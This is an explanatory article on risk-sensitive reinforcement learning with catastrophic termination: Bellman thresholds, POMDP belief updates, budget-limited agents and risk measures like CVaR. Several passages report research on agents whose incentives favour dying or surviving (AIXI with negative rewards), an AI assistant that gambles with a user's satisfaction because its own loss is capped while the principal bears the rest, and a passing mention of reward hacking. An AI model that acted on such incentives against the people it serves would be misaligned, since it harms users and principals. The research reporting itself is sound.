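# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning under partial observability: expected return against rare catastrophic termination

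## What does it mean for an agent to risk ending its own run?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot controller, a game-playing program, a language model) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ordinary methods maximize average reward. Risk-sensitive methods also account for how much outcomes vary, and especially for how bad the rare bad ones are. The difference matters most when an agent can earn more by accepting a small chance that its run ends permanently. This risk is harder to handle under partial observability, when the agent has only incomplete or noisy information about its situation and so cannot tell how large that chance is.

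A small example contains most of the problem. At each step, an agent chooses between two actions, fast and slow, much as a delivery robot might take a staircase at speed or with care. Slow earns a reward of 1 and never ends the episode. Fast earns 2, but with probability h the episode ends after the agent collects that reward. The probability that a given step ends in catastrophic termination is called the hazard, so the hazard is h for fast and zero for slow.

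### States, rewards and returns

The usual model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, knowing the past doesn't improve a forecast of the next state and reward. The two-speed example has two states, "running" and "ended".

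A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. "Always fast" and "always slow" are both policies. What a policy earns over an episode is its return, the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps late counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and an agent that always goes slow has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever. Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that the expected return is the same if rewards keep their full weight but the run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does. On this reading, an agent with γ = 0.9 already has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and going fast adds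 to that risk.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the return one can expect from state s onward if the agent follows that policy. It obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which takes its name from Richard Bellman, who formulated the first of these models in the 1950s. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next:

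V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where a is the action the policy picks in s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. For the two simple policies this becomes:

- always fast: V(running) = 2 + γ · [(1 − h) · V(running) + h · V(ended)]
- always slow: V(running) = 1 + γ · V(running)

An optimal policy satisfies a similar equation, in which the value of the running state is the larger of the two right-hand sides, both computed with the optimal values.

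### What termination takes away

The equations still need a value for V(ended). In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives only zero rewards (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). V(ended) is therefore zero, and the equation for always fast gives 2 + γ · V(running) − γ · h · V(running). The last term is the whole effect of the hazard, with no separate penalty for ending. The agent loses the future rewards it would otherwise have had, so the same hazard reduces the value more when that future is worth more.

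Giving termination a value of zero is a modelling choice that matters. Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) without changing the ranking of policies, but the ranking may change if the task can end. In the two-speed example, subtracting 3 from both rewards leaves −1 for fast and −2 for slow, so an early end now spares the agent further losses.

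Designers can also represent the same mishap without termination. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that may run its battery flat while searching. If it does, it receives a reward of −3, and someone has to rescue it before it carries on with a full battery. Their pole-balancing task can be set up either way. The episode can end when the pole falls, with a reward of 1 for each step before that, or the task can continue after a reset, with a reward of −1 for each fall. In both versions the best policy keeps the pole up as long as possible. But the designer sets the penalty for a fall directly in the resetting version, while in the terminating version it depends on how much reward the agent could still have earned.

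### When the state is hidden

An MDP assumes that the agent always knows the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives observations instead. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must treat all situations that look alike in the same way. To do better it needs its history, the record of past actions and observations. That record grows without limit, but for an agent that maximises expected return a compact summary of it loses nothing: the belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

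b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · [Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets, taken over the old states s, updates the old belief to account for the action's possible effects. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To apply the rule, suppose the hazard h of going fast depends on a condition that the agent cannot see and that stays fixed throughout the episode. The hazard is 0.01 in calm conditions and 0.2 in dangerous ones. At each step, a warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if conditions are dangerous and 0.2 if they are calm. The agent initially assigns probability 0.1 to dangerous conditions.

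Now the light comes on. The probability of danger with the light on was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of calm with the light on was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The new belief in danger is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Although the light is right four times out of five, calm is still more likely after one warning because it was much more common beforehand. If the agent goes slow and the light comes on again, the belief in danger rises to 0.64. If the light had stayed off at the first reading, the belief would have fallen to about 0.03.

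Here the action does not change the hidden condition, but in an example from Kaelbling and colleagues it does. A robot is in a row of four cells, the third of which is a recognisable goal, and is equally likely to be in any of the other three. A move east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot west. If the robot tries to move east and does not see the goal, it can rule out the third cell, and its belief becomes 10% for the first cell and 45% each for the second and fourth. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth cell, at the east end, rises to 74%.

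In the best-known toy problem in the field, from the same paper, the agent must give up some reward to gather information. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives +10, and listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other, then open the door with fewer growls. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference must be five. Opening the tiger's door doesn't end the run, because the game resets after either door is opened and the agent keeps playing.

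### Equal averages, unequal runs

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected value of cumulative reward. An agent built on that principle is risk-neutral. It ranks policies by expected return alone, so it treats two policies with the same mean return as equally good, however much their individual runs differ.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a sure payment of 50 with a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 50, but most people take the sure payment.

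The two-speed example produces the same situation when γ = 0.9 and h = 1/9, where both simple policies have a mean return of exactly 10. The always-slow policy returns 10 every time. The always-fast policy returns 2 if the first step is fatal, which happens in one run out of nine, and close to 20 if the agent lasts a long time. About 21% of its runs return less than 5 and about 22% return more than 15, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two policies, but a risk-sensitive agent may prefer one because it maximises a risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number.

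If the run stops with probability 0.1 after each step, an agent that always goes slow still collects 10 on average, but one run in ten ends after the first step with a total of 1. The two readings of discounting therefore agree only on the mean return, so a risk-sensitive agent may need to know whether γ represents impatience or a real chance of stopping.

Whether the spread of returns should matter depends partly on who bears it. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) notes that expected value is a natural criterion when a policy runs many times and good and bad runs average out. The owner of a thousand delivery robots may be in that position. Rigter's contrasting example is an aggressive medical treatment that may give most patients the best result but seriously harm a few. Each patient goes through the treatment once, so good and bad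 outcomes don't average out for them.

### Chance, hidden state and unknown probabilities

An agent in the two-speed example can face three kinds of uncertainty about whether its run will end. Even if it knows that h is exactly 0.1, it can't tell whether the next fast step will be its last. This is chance in the world, or aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. The agent may also know how the calm and dangerous conditions and the warning light work, but not which condition holds today. Further observations can reduce this uncertainty about a hidden state. Finally, the agent may not know the probabilities themselves, such as how likely dangerous conditions are to end the run or how often the light is wrong. Rigter uses the common term epistemic uncertainty for this ignorance of the model, which gathering data reduces.

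A standard POMDP models chance and hidden state but assumes that the probabilities are known. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, states that the decision maker knows every element of the model but not the current state. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually has no model and must learn from samples of experience.

However, an agent with a prior distribution over possible models can treat unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state and update its belief about the true model from experience. Rigter describes the resulting Bayes-adaptive MDP as a special class of POMDP. Without a credible prior, a designer may use a robust method, which optimizes performance under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. The resulting policy may do worse in the great majority of cases in order to do better in a very unlikely one.

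These distinctions can matter even when the immediate risk is the same. An agent that knows h is 0.1 and an agent that considers h equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 both face a 10% chance of termination on their first fast step, but only the second has something to learn about h.

### Early history

Doubts about using the average to guide choices are older than MDPs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace them to Daniel Bernoulli's St. Petersburg paradox of 1738, and in finance Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 to weigh an investment's mean income against its variance. Howard and Matheson (1972) brought the idea to sequential decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They maximised the certain equivalent of the reward, which is the sure amount that the decision maker would value as highly as the uncertain stream. They also assumed constant risk sensitivity, which means that adding a fixed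 sum to every outcome raises the certain equivalent by the same sum. Their paper gave solution methods for processes of finite and infinite duration. It also gave the field its name, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean specifically the entropic risk measure, the criterion that follows from this assumption and weights outcomes exponentially.

Work on hidden states began separately and somewhat earlier. By Monahan's account, Albert Shiryaev and Eugene Dynkin first studied the control of random processes with incomplete state information, and Alvin Drake developed the first explicit POMDP. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, formulated the finite-horizon problem as a stochastic control problem. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that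 with finitely many steps left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief, and used this property to compute optimal policies. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought this work from operations research into artificial intelligence.

Combining the two lines of research took longer. Peter Whittle and others worked out the case of linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (1994), James, Baras and Elliott solved a finite-horizon problem for nonlinear systems and showed that it becomes the ordinary risk-neutral problem as sensitivity to risk approaches zero.

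Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus, in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models*, explain what had held the subject back. Shiryaev had proved in the 1960s that the belief is a sufficient summary of the past when the objective is an expected sum, but not when it is non-additive, as the exponential objective is. At least one later paper overlooked this, so its claim to have found optimal policies was invalid. The sufficient summary for the exponential objective weights each hidden state by both its probability and how well the run has gone so far.

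Other objectives need different summaries. In *Multivariate Utility Optimization with an Application to Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer still found only "partial progress" in combining risk sensitivity with partial observability, most of it confined to the exponential case. A more general method by Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder tracks an infinite-dimensional joint distribution over the hidden state and the total accumulated so far. For objectives that are sums of a few exponentials, Laschos and colleagues offered a method that takes less computation and tracks one belief-like distribution for each exponential.

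## When does an agent that maximises expected return avoid a fatal risk?

A risk-neutral agent avoids a fatal risk only when the expected loss of future reward from termination exceeds the extra reward from taking the risk. In the two-speed example, a few lines of algebra give the break-even point.

### The largest hazard worth taking

With V(ended) at zero, the equation for always fast is V = 2 + γ(1 − h)V. Solving it, and its counterpart for always slow, gives:

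- always fast: V = 2 / (1 − γ(1 − h))
- always slow: V = 1 / (1 − γ)

The agent faces the same choice at every step until the run ends, so one of these two policies is optimal. Fast is worth more when 2(1 − γ) is greater than 1 − γ + γh, which simplifies to:

h < (1 − γ) / γ

Going fast earns an extra reward of 1, and a slow agent's rewards after the current step have a discounted value of γ/(1 − γ). The hazard threshold below which the agent goes fast is 1 divided by this value, or (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9, the later rewards are worth 9, so the agent accepts any hazard below 1/9, or 11.1%. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 99, and the threshold drops to 1.0%. If γ is below 0.5, they are worth less than the extra reward, and the agent goes fast even when doing so is certain to end the run.

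These hazards apply at each step, so even a small one accumulates over a run. At γ = 0.99, the agent still goes fast when h is 0.9%, although about 60% of its runs will then end within 100 steps.

The threshold also depends on whether the agent collects its reward on the fatal step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example close to the two-speed game. One action safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run, in which case the agent gets no reward on that step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. If the agent kept the reward from the fatal step, the risky policy would be worth 4/3, more than the safe one. In the two-speed example, withholding that reward changes the threshold to (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 9.1% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99,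 withholding it barely changes the threshold.

A designer who wants more caution can subtract a penalty C when the run ends. The value of always fast becomes (2 − hC) / (1 − γ(1 − h)), and the threshold becomes:

h < (1 − γ) / (γ + C(1 − γ))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 − γ gives 1 / (γ/(1 − γ) + C), so the penalty C adds to the future return that the agent already stands to lose.

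| Discount factor | Value of a slow agent's future | Threshold with no penalty | Threshold with C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The same penalty cuts the impatient agent's threshold by a factor of twelve but barely changes the most patient agent's. No finite penalty brings the threshold to zero. To stop an agent with γ = 0.9 from accepting a one-in-a-million hazard for one extra point, the designer would have to set C at about a million.

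In a run of fixed length, the agent also has less future reward to lose as the end approaches. Suppose there is no discounting and h is 20%. Working backwards from the last step shows that the best policy is to go slow until four steps remain and then go fast for all four, although 59% of runs terminate during those steps. On the last step the agent goes fast whatever the hazard, because no future reward remains.

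### When the future is worth less than nothing

All of this assumes that continuing is worth more than terminating. If the rewards are −2 for slow and −1 for fast, always choosing slow has a return of −20 at γ = 0.9. Always choosing fast has a return of −10 if it is safe and −1 if it ends the run at once, so a higher hazard makes fast more attractive.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. In some of its models of the world, the probabilities of the next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further observation can't act again.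 They showed that every policy has the same value under this interpretation as it would if death led to a permanent state with zero reward, so the model doesn't need to specify that reward explicitly.

If no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it, as long as some alternative has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, because the value of death stays fixed at zero.

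Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would shut itself down once it was competent enough, before it became dangerously capable. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself pose a risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

An agent that has to learn its environment can also become falsely confident that a risk is safe. Suppose it initially considers h equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, goes fast ten times and survives. Its belief in the dangerous version falls from 50% to about 10%. The inference is valid, but the one event that would have raised its belief in danger is its own termination, which it can't learn from. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually follows, even when the true risk persists. This false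 confidence comes only from taking risks and surviving, so an agent that always stays back from a cliff learns nothing about whether jumping would be fatal.

Wyeth and Hutter later questioned whether missing probability should be interpreted as death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and they propose that missing probability could equally represent ignorance, since some of the agent's models may stop making predictions. This weakens the conclusions about whether AIXI would act to survive, but it doesn't affect ordinary reinforcement learning, where the end of an episode has a value of zero by convention.

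This effect has also arisen by accident in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations and a second network supplies the reward by judging how expert-like its behaviour is. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that one common reward formula is always negative, so the agent tends to end episodes as soon as it can, while formulas that are always positive encourage it to prolong them. An earlier remedy was to learn a reward for the terminal state as well. The test suite *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the bias with two tiny tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or stop early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping scores very well on the second because of that bias rather than what it has learned. *Intentionally-underestimated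 Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes setting the value after a failure too low, so that negative ordinary rewards alone don't lead an agent back to failure.

### Limited liability and survival

The hazard in the two-speed example never changes. In many real cases termination comes from running out of something, such as money, energy or a customer's patience, and the danger depends on how much is left. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model this with a budget b that rises and falls with the agent's rewards but can't go below zero:

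new b = b + max(−b, R)

The run ends if the budget reaches zero, so an agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 records a loss of only 10. The clipped reward is the larger of −b and R, where b is the current budget and R is the reward before clipping. The agent maximises the expected undiscounted sum of clipped rewards over a fixed number of rounds. This is the same as maximising the expected final budget, because each clipped reward equals the change in the budget.

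Jarne Ornia and colleagues split the value of a policy with budget b at round t into two parts:

v_t(b) = E[clipped reward] + Σ P(b′ | b) · v_{t+1}(b′)

where the sum runs over next budgets b′ above zero. They call the first part limited liability, after the rule that a company's shareholders can lose only what they put in. It favours gambles whose worst outcomes are larger than the budget. The second part is the value of survival, and it favours caution.

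Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The user may be satisfied (+10), neutral (+1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). The user leaves once the total reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected clipped reward at budget 10 | Chance of termination at budget 10 |
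|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 10% |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 5% |

Without a budget, the moderate answer is best, with an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With a budget of 10 and one round left, a bad outcome lowers the agent's return by only 10. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the extreme answer 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the agent picks the extreme answer, despite its 5% chance of infuriating the user. In a final round, the agent makes this choice whenever its budget is below 50.

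A larger budget can reduce the assistant's expected gain. In the last round, its best choice is worth 9 with a budget of 10 but only 7 with a budget of 50, because it has more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the value of optimal play in the last round never rises as the budget grows.

### How budget and horizon change the choice

With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. The proof uses the fact that an agent can't go bankrupt if its budget exceeds the largest possible loss in one round multiplied by the number of rounds left.

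At low budgets the outcome depends on the horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' first theorem gives a condition under which the agent picks the action most likely to survive the next round:

d ≥ (g + v_max − v_min) / v_max

Here d is that action's smallest advantage in survival probability over the alternatives, g is the largest expected clipped reward it gives up in this round, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of future play across the possible budgets. When the remaining horizon is long, v_max is large, and a small survival advantage can be enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue informally that v_max grows with the number of rounds while the gap between v_max and v_min grows more slowly, since an agent can often escape a low budget in a few steps and play normally afterwards.

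A second theorem gives the same kind of condition for survival to the end of the run. The safest action maximises expected return if its survival advantage, multiplied by the current budget, is at least as large as the return it gives up in runs that survive. The budget appears because the agent loses it by failing.

The third theorem covers small budgets close to the end, where the agent may choose the action with the best upside, counting only its good outcomes and their probabilities. In the final round, as the budget approaches zero, the size of the possible losses stops affecting its choice.

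In the assistant example, the optimal policy picks the extreme answer when few rounds remain. Over long horizons, the assistant asks for more detail while its budget is low and switches to the moderate answer once the budget is above 20. The optimal policy becomes cautious at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, which is surprisingly long. At a budget of 10, asking for detail gives up 8 points now to remove a 5% risk of termination, so the expected return from surviving must be at least roughly 160 points for asking to be the better choice. The true threshold is higher because a question adds only 1 to the budget, while a successful answer adds 10.

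Jarne Ornia and colleagues also simulated a gambling game that is small enough to solve by hand, and tried it on a few language models. The agent starts with 1 and plays three rounds. In each round it can take a sure 1 or toss a coin that wins or loses 10. The toss gains 0 on average, so without the budget rule the agent would have no reason to choose it. With the rule, an agent that tosses first and then plays optimally has an expected final budget of 6.875, against 6.5 if it takes the sure 1 first. After a first win it holds 11 and tosses again, because even a loss would leave it with 1 and another chance to gamble with only 1 to lose. If the game lasts ten rounds, it is better to take the sure 1 first.

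Gambling is worthwhile here only because losses can overshoot zero. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the condition precise for an investor who stakes a fixed share of wealth each period and must stop if wealth falls to a set boundary. The investor maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, so is already more cautious about money than a risk-neutral agent. The benchmark is the Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that would maximise growth without a boundary.

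If wealth moves continuously, it meets the boundary exactly, and the best stake is below the Kelly fraction whenever the boundary is within reach. If wealth moves in jumps, the best stake can exceed the Kelly fraction, but only when a loss can carry wealth below the amount the investor receives on stopping. In one example, an investor with 105 faces a boundary at 100 and receives 90 on stopping. If the investor stakes about 22% and loses, the position is worth roughly 82, but the stopping rule still pays 90. Longer horizons do not always mean more caution, because over a very long run growth dilutes the one-off cost of being stopped, and the best stake settles at a level that does not depend on that cost.

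### Why a larger penalty may not help

Limited liability is a problem when someone else bears the rest of the loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a principal (the person or company the agent acts for) who pays the full −100 when a user is very dissatisfied. At a budget of 10 in the final round, the extreme answer is worth 9 to the agent but 4.5 to the principal.

Raising the penalty for the bad outcome from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the agent's choice, because its clipped loss is still 10, but it lowers the extreme answer's expected reward for the principal to −40.5. The penalty C worked in the two-speed example because the agent received all of it, whereas here the budget caps the agent's loss. A designer who can subtract the full penalty from the return, whatever the budget, doesn't face this problem. The cap is more plausible when rewards stand for a real resource, as Jarne Ornia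 and colleagues intend, because a bankrupt trading program, for example, has no more money to lose.

Their alternative is to reward a different outcome. They assume that the principal can adjust the reward for each outcome and budget but can't reward an action directly. A large enough bonus can then guarantee that the agent avoids a bad outcome, provided that some other action leads to an entirely separate set of outcomes. Asking for detail is such an action, because it always leaves the user neutral and neither answer ever does. In the final round with a budget of 10, a bonus of just over 8 for leaving the user neutral makes the assistant ask.

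This solution is not very satisfying for the principal, who gets a question worth 1 when a moderate answer would have been worth 7. A bonus for satisfying users can't make the moderate answer rank above the extreme one, because the extreme answer satisfies users slightly more often. If the agent couldn't ask a question, the method would offer no guarantee.

The other remedy is to have the agent plan over more rounds, because agents with short horizons gamble and a principal may care about consequences well beyond the agent's horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is proportional to the current value of play divided by the safer action's survival advantage, so a small advantage requires many extra rounds. A longer horizon also has a drawback, because an assistant with a low budget may then spend many rounds asking questions.

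Both remedies come from a model with a single discrete resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that changing the rewards in practice could have side effects, including reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

### Caution in growth, gambling in decline

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, finds that an agent near ruin can be cautious or gamble, even without limited liability. The state S is a whole number that measures the distance from catastrophe, and the run ends when S reaches zero or less. A safe action changes S by a fixed amount, while a risky action raises S with probability p and otherwise lowers it. The reward is the full change in S, even when a loss takes S below zero, and catastrophe can carry a further penalty.

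In a growth environment, both actions improve the agent's position on average, and the risky one improves it more. In Chen's main example, the safe action gains 1, while the risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty for catastrophe is 100. The optimal policy still takes the safe action in all 30 states where a single loss would be fatal. The agent gains one point at a time until it can survive a loss, and then it starts taking the risky action.

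In a decline environment, both actions lose on average, and the risky one loses slightly more. In Chen's example, the safe action loses 16, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The optimal policy is to take the safe action far from catastrophe and gamble in the last 16 states, where even the safe action would end the run. The agent will eventually fail under any policy, but each step of delay reduces the weight of the 100,000 penalty for failing by 5%. Postponing failure by one step is therefore worth nearly 5,000 points, far more than the gamble's extra average loss of 2.

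Whether the agent gambles depends largely on the size of that penalty. If catastrophe carried no penalty, the safe action in those last 16 states would lose 16 points and end the episode. Gambling would lose 18 on average and leave a surviving agent with further losses to come, so the agent would choose the safe action and accept catastrophe, much like the agents with negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' proof. In this example, gambling becomes worthwhile only when the penalty reaches a few hundred points. The states nearest catastrophe favoured the gamble in all 69 decline environments that Chen solved, but this can't hold for declines in which the penalty is small.

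### Loss aversion without a preference for it

Chen compares these policies with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose, and they weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Chen's agent has none of these preferences built in, so any resemblance comes from the catastrophe boundary and the discounting of future rewards.

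To measure the asymmetry, Chen divides the fall in value after a loss by the rise in value after a win:

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S − loss)] / [V(S + win) − V(S)]

In growth environments this ratio settles to a constant far from catastrophe. There the agent always takes the risky action, and its value falls slightly short of what it would be with no boundary at all. The shortfall shrinks by a constant factor z for every win's worth of extra distance. If r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, a loss multiplies the shortfall by z^(−r). The Bellman equation then requires:

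γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

with z between 0 and 1, and the ratio settles at:

λ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

When wins and losses are the same size, r is 1 and the second formula reduces to 1/z. With p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, the first becomes 0.6175z + 0.3325/z = 1. Multiplying by z gives a quadratic:

0.6175z² − z + 0.3325 = 0

Its roots are (1 ± √0.1787) / 1.235, or about 0.467 and 1.152. The larger root would make the shortfall grow with distance from catastrophe, so z is 0.467 and λ is 1/0.467 = 2.14. A win cuts the shortfall by 53% and an equal loss raises it by 114%.

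The result is close to the human figure of 2.25, but that closeness depends heavily on the choice of p. At the same discount factor, λ is 1.55 for p = 0.55 and 4.34 for p = 0.80. The ratio also does not show that the agent is reluctant to gamble, because it applies far from catastrophe, where both changes in value are tiny and the agent always takes the risky action. Chen warns against treating λ as an estimate of the psychological quantity and does not claim that the mechanism explains human behaviour.

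The formula closely matches numerical solutions. Chen solved 495 configurations with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The formula's median error was 0.14% across the 343 growth solutions used to check it. Chen also separated the effect of the boundary from that of making losses larger than wins, and the boundary contributed more in all 48 combinations tested.

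An agent can also learn these values without knowing the rules in advance. Chen trained an agent with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it from experience. After 500,000 episodes, the learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in growth and 1.00 in decline, and the safe and gambling zones both appeared. The conditions made learning easier, because episodes started at random states, the agent kept exploring at a fixed high rate, and it could fail as often as it needed to learn where the danger was. Chen also added random noise to the transitions, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss. This changed λ by less than 10% and did not alter the overall pattern of behaviour.

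An observer who didn't know about the boundary could easily misjudge such an agent's attitude to risk. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with their investor by calculating how much risk aversion would explain its stake near the boundary in a model with no boundary. The calculated risk aversion rises sharply as the investor gets closer to being stopped, although its objective never changes.

The models of Jarne Ornia and colleagues and of Chen both assume full observability, and Chen leaves partial observability to future work. The assistant always knows exactly how much patience its user has left. In the last round, it should give the extreme answer when the user's patience budget is 10 and the moderate answer when it is 60, but it could not choose correctly if it could not tell the two users apart.

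## How do risk-sensitive objectives change the choice?

A risk-sensitive agent may refuse a gamble that would raise its average return. Its decision depends on its risk measure and on a parameter that sets how cautious it is. One example is enough to compare the common measures. The agent chooses between a certain return of 1 and a gamble that returns 2 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. The gamble has a mean return of 1.48, so a risk-neutral agent takes it.

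### One gamble, five measures

The mean-variance criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

mean − λ · variance

The gamble's variance is 26.8, so the agent refuses it when λ is above 0.48/26.8, or about 0.018. Variance counts unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones, so the agent can reject an option that could only help it. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.02 holds a sure 1 and someone offers it a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of an extra 100. The ticket raises the mean to 2 but adds a variance of 99, so the score falls from 1 to 0.02 and the agent turns the ticket down.

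The entropic risk measure replaces the variance with an exponential. Su, Hau and colleagues, in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, write it for rewards as:

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βX)]

A larger β makes the agent more averse to risk. The exponential grows quickly as X falls, so the worst outcomes dominate the measure. For small β, the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.01 the gamble scores 1.32 and the agent takes it. The agent switches to the sure payment at about β = 0.023, and at β = 0.1 the gamble scores −8.3.

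Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the returns. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines VaR at level α as the largest number z for which the probability of a return below z is at most α. At 5%, the gamble's VaR is 2, because it returns less than 2 only 1% of the time. It would still be 2 if the loss were 50 million. The catastrophe affects VaR only at levels below 1%, where VaR falls to −50.

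Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 5% here consists of the 1% of catastrophes and another 4% of ordinary wins:

CVaR at 5% = (0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 2) / 0.05 = −8.4

For any level α of at least 1%, the same calculation gives a CVaR of 2 − 0.52/α. This is below 1 when α is below 0.52, so an agent that considers only the worst half of outcomes refuses the gamble. CVaR is the mean at α = 1 and becomes the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero.

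Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, turns the entropic measure into one with a level like CVaR's. It is the highest value, over all β above zero, of:

ERM_β(X) + (1/β) · log α

At 5% this comes to −37.9. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level.

| Objective | Setting | Score of the gamble | The agent refuses the gamble if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 1.48 | never |
| Mean-variance | λ = 0.02 | 0.94 | λ is above 0.018 |
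| Entropic | β = 0.1 | −8.3 | β is above 0.023 |
| VaR | α = 5% | 2 | α is below 1% |
| CVaR | α = 5% | −8.4 | α is below 52% |
| EVaR | α = 5% | −37.9 | α is below 99.7% |

### Coherence, and CVaR as a worst case

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and they called measures with these properties coherent. For returns, the properties are:

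- improving every outcome never lowers the score
- adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the score by that sum
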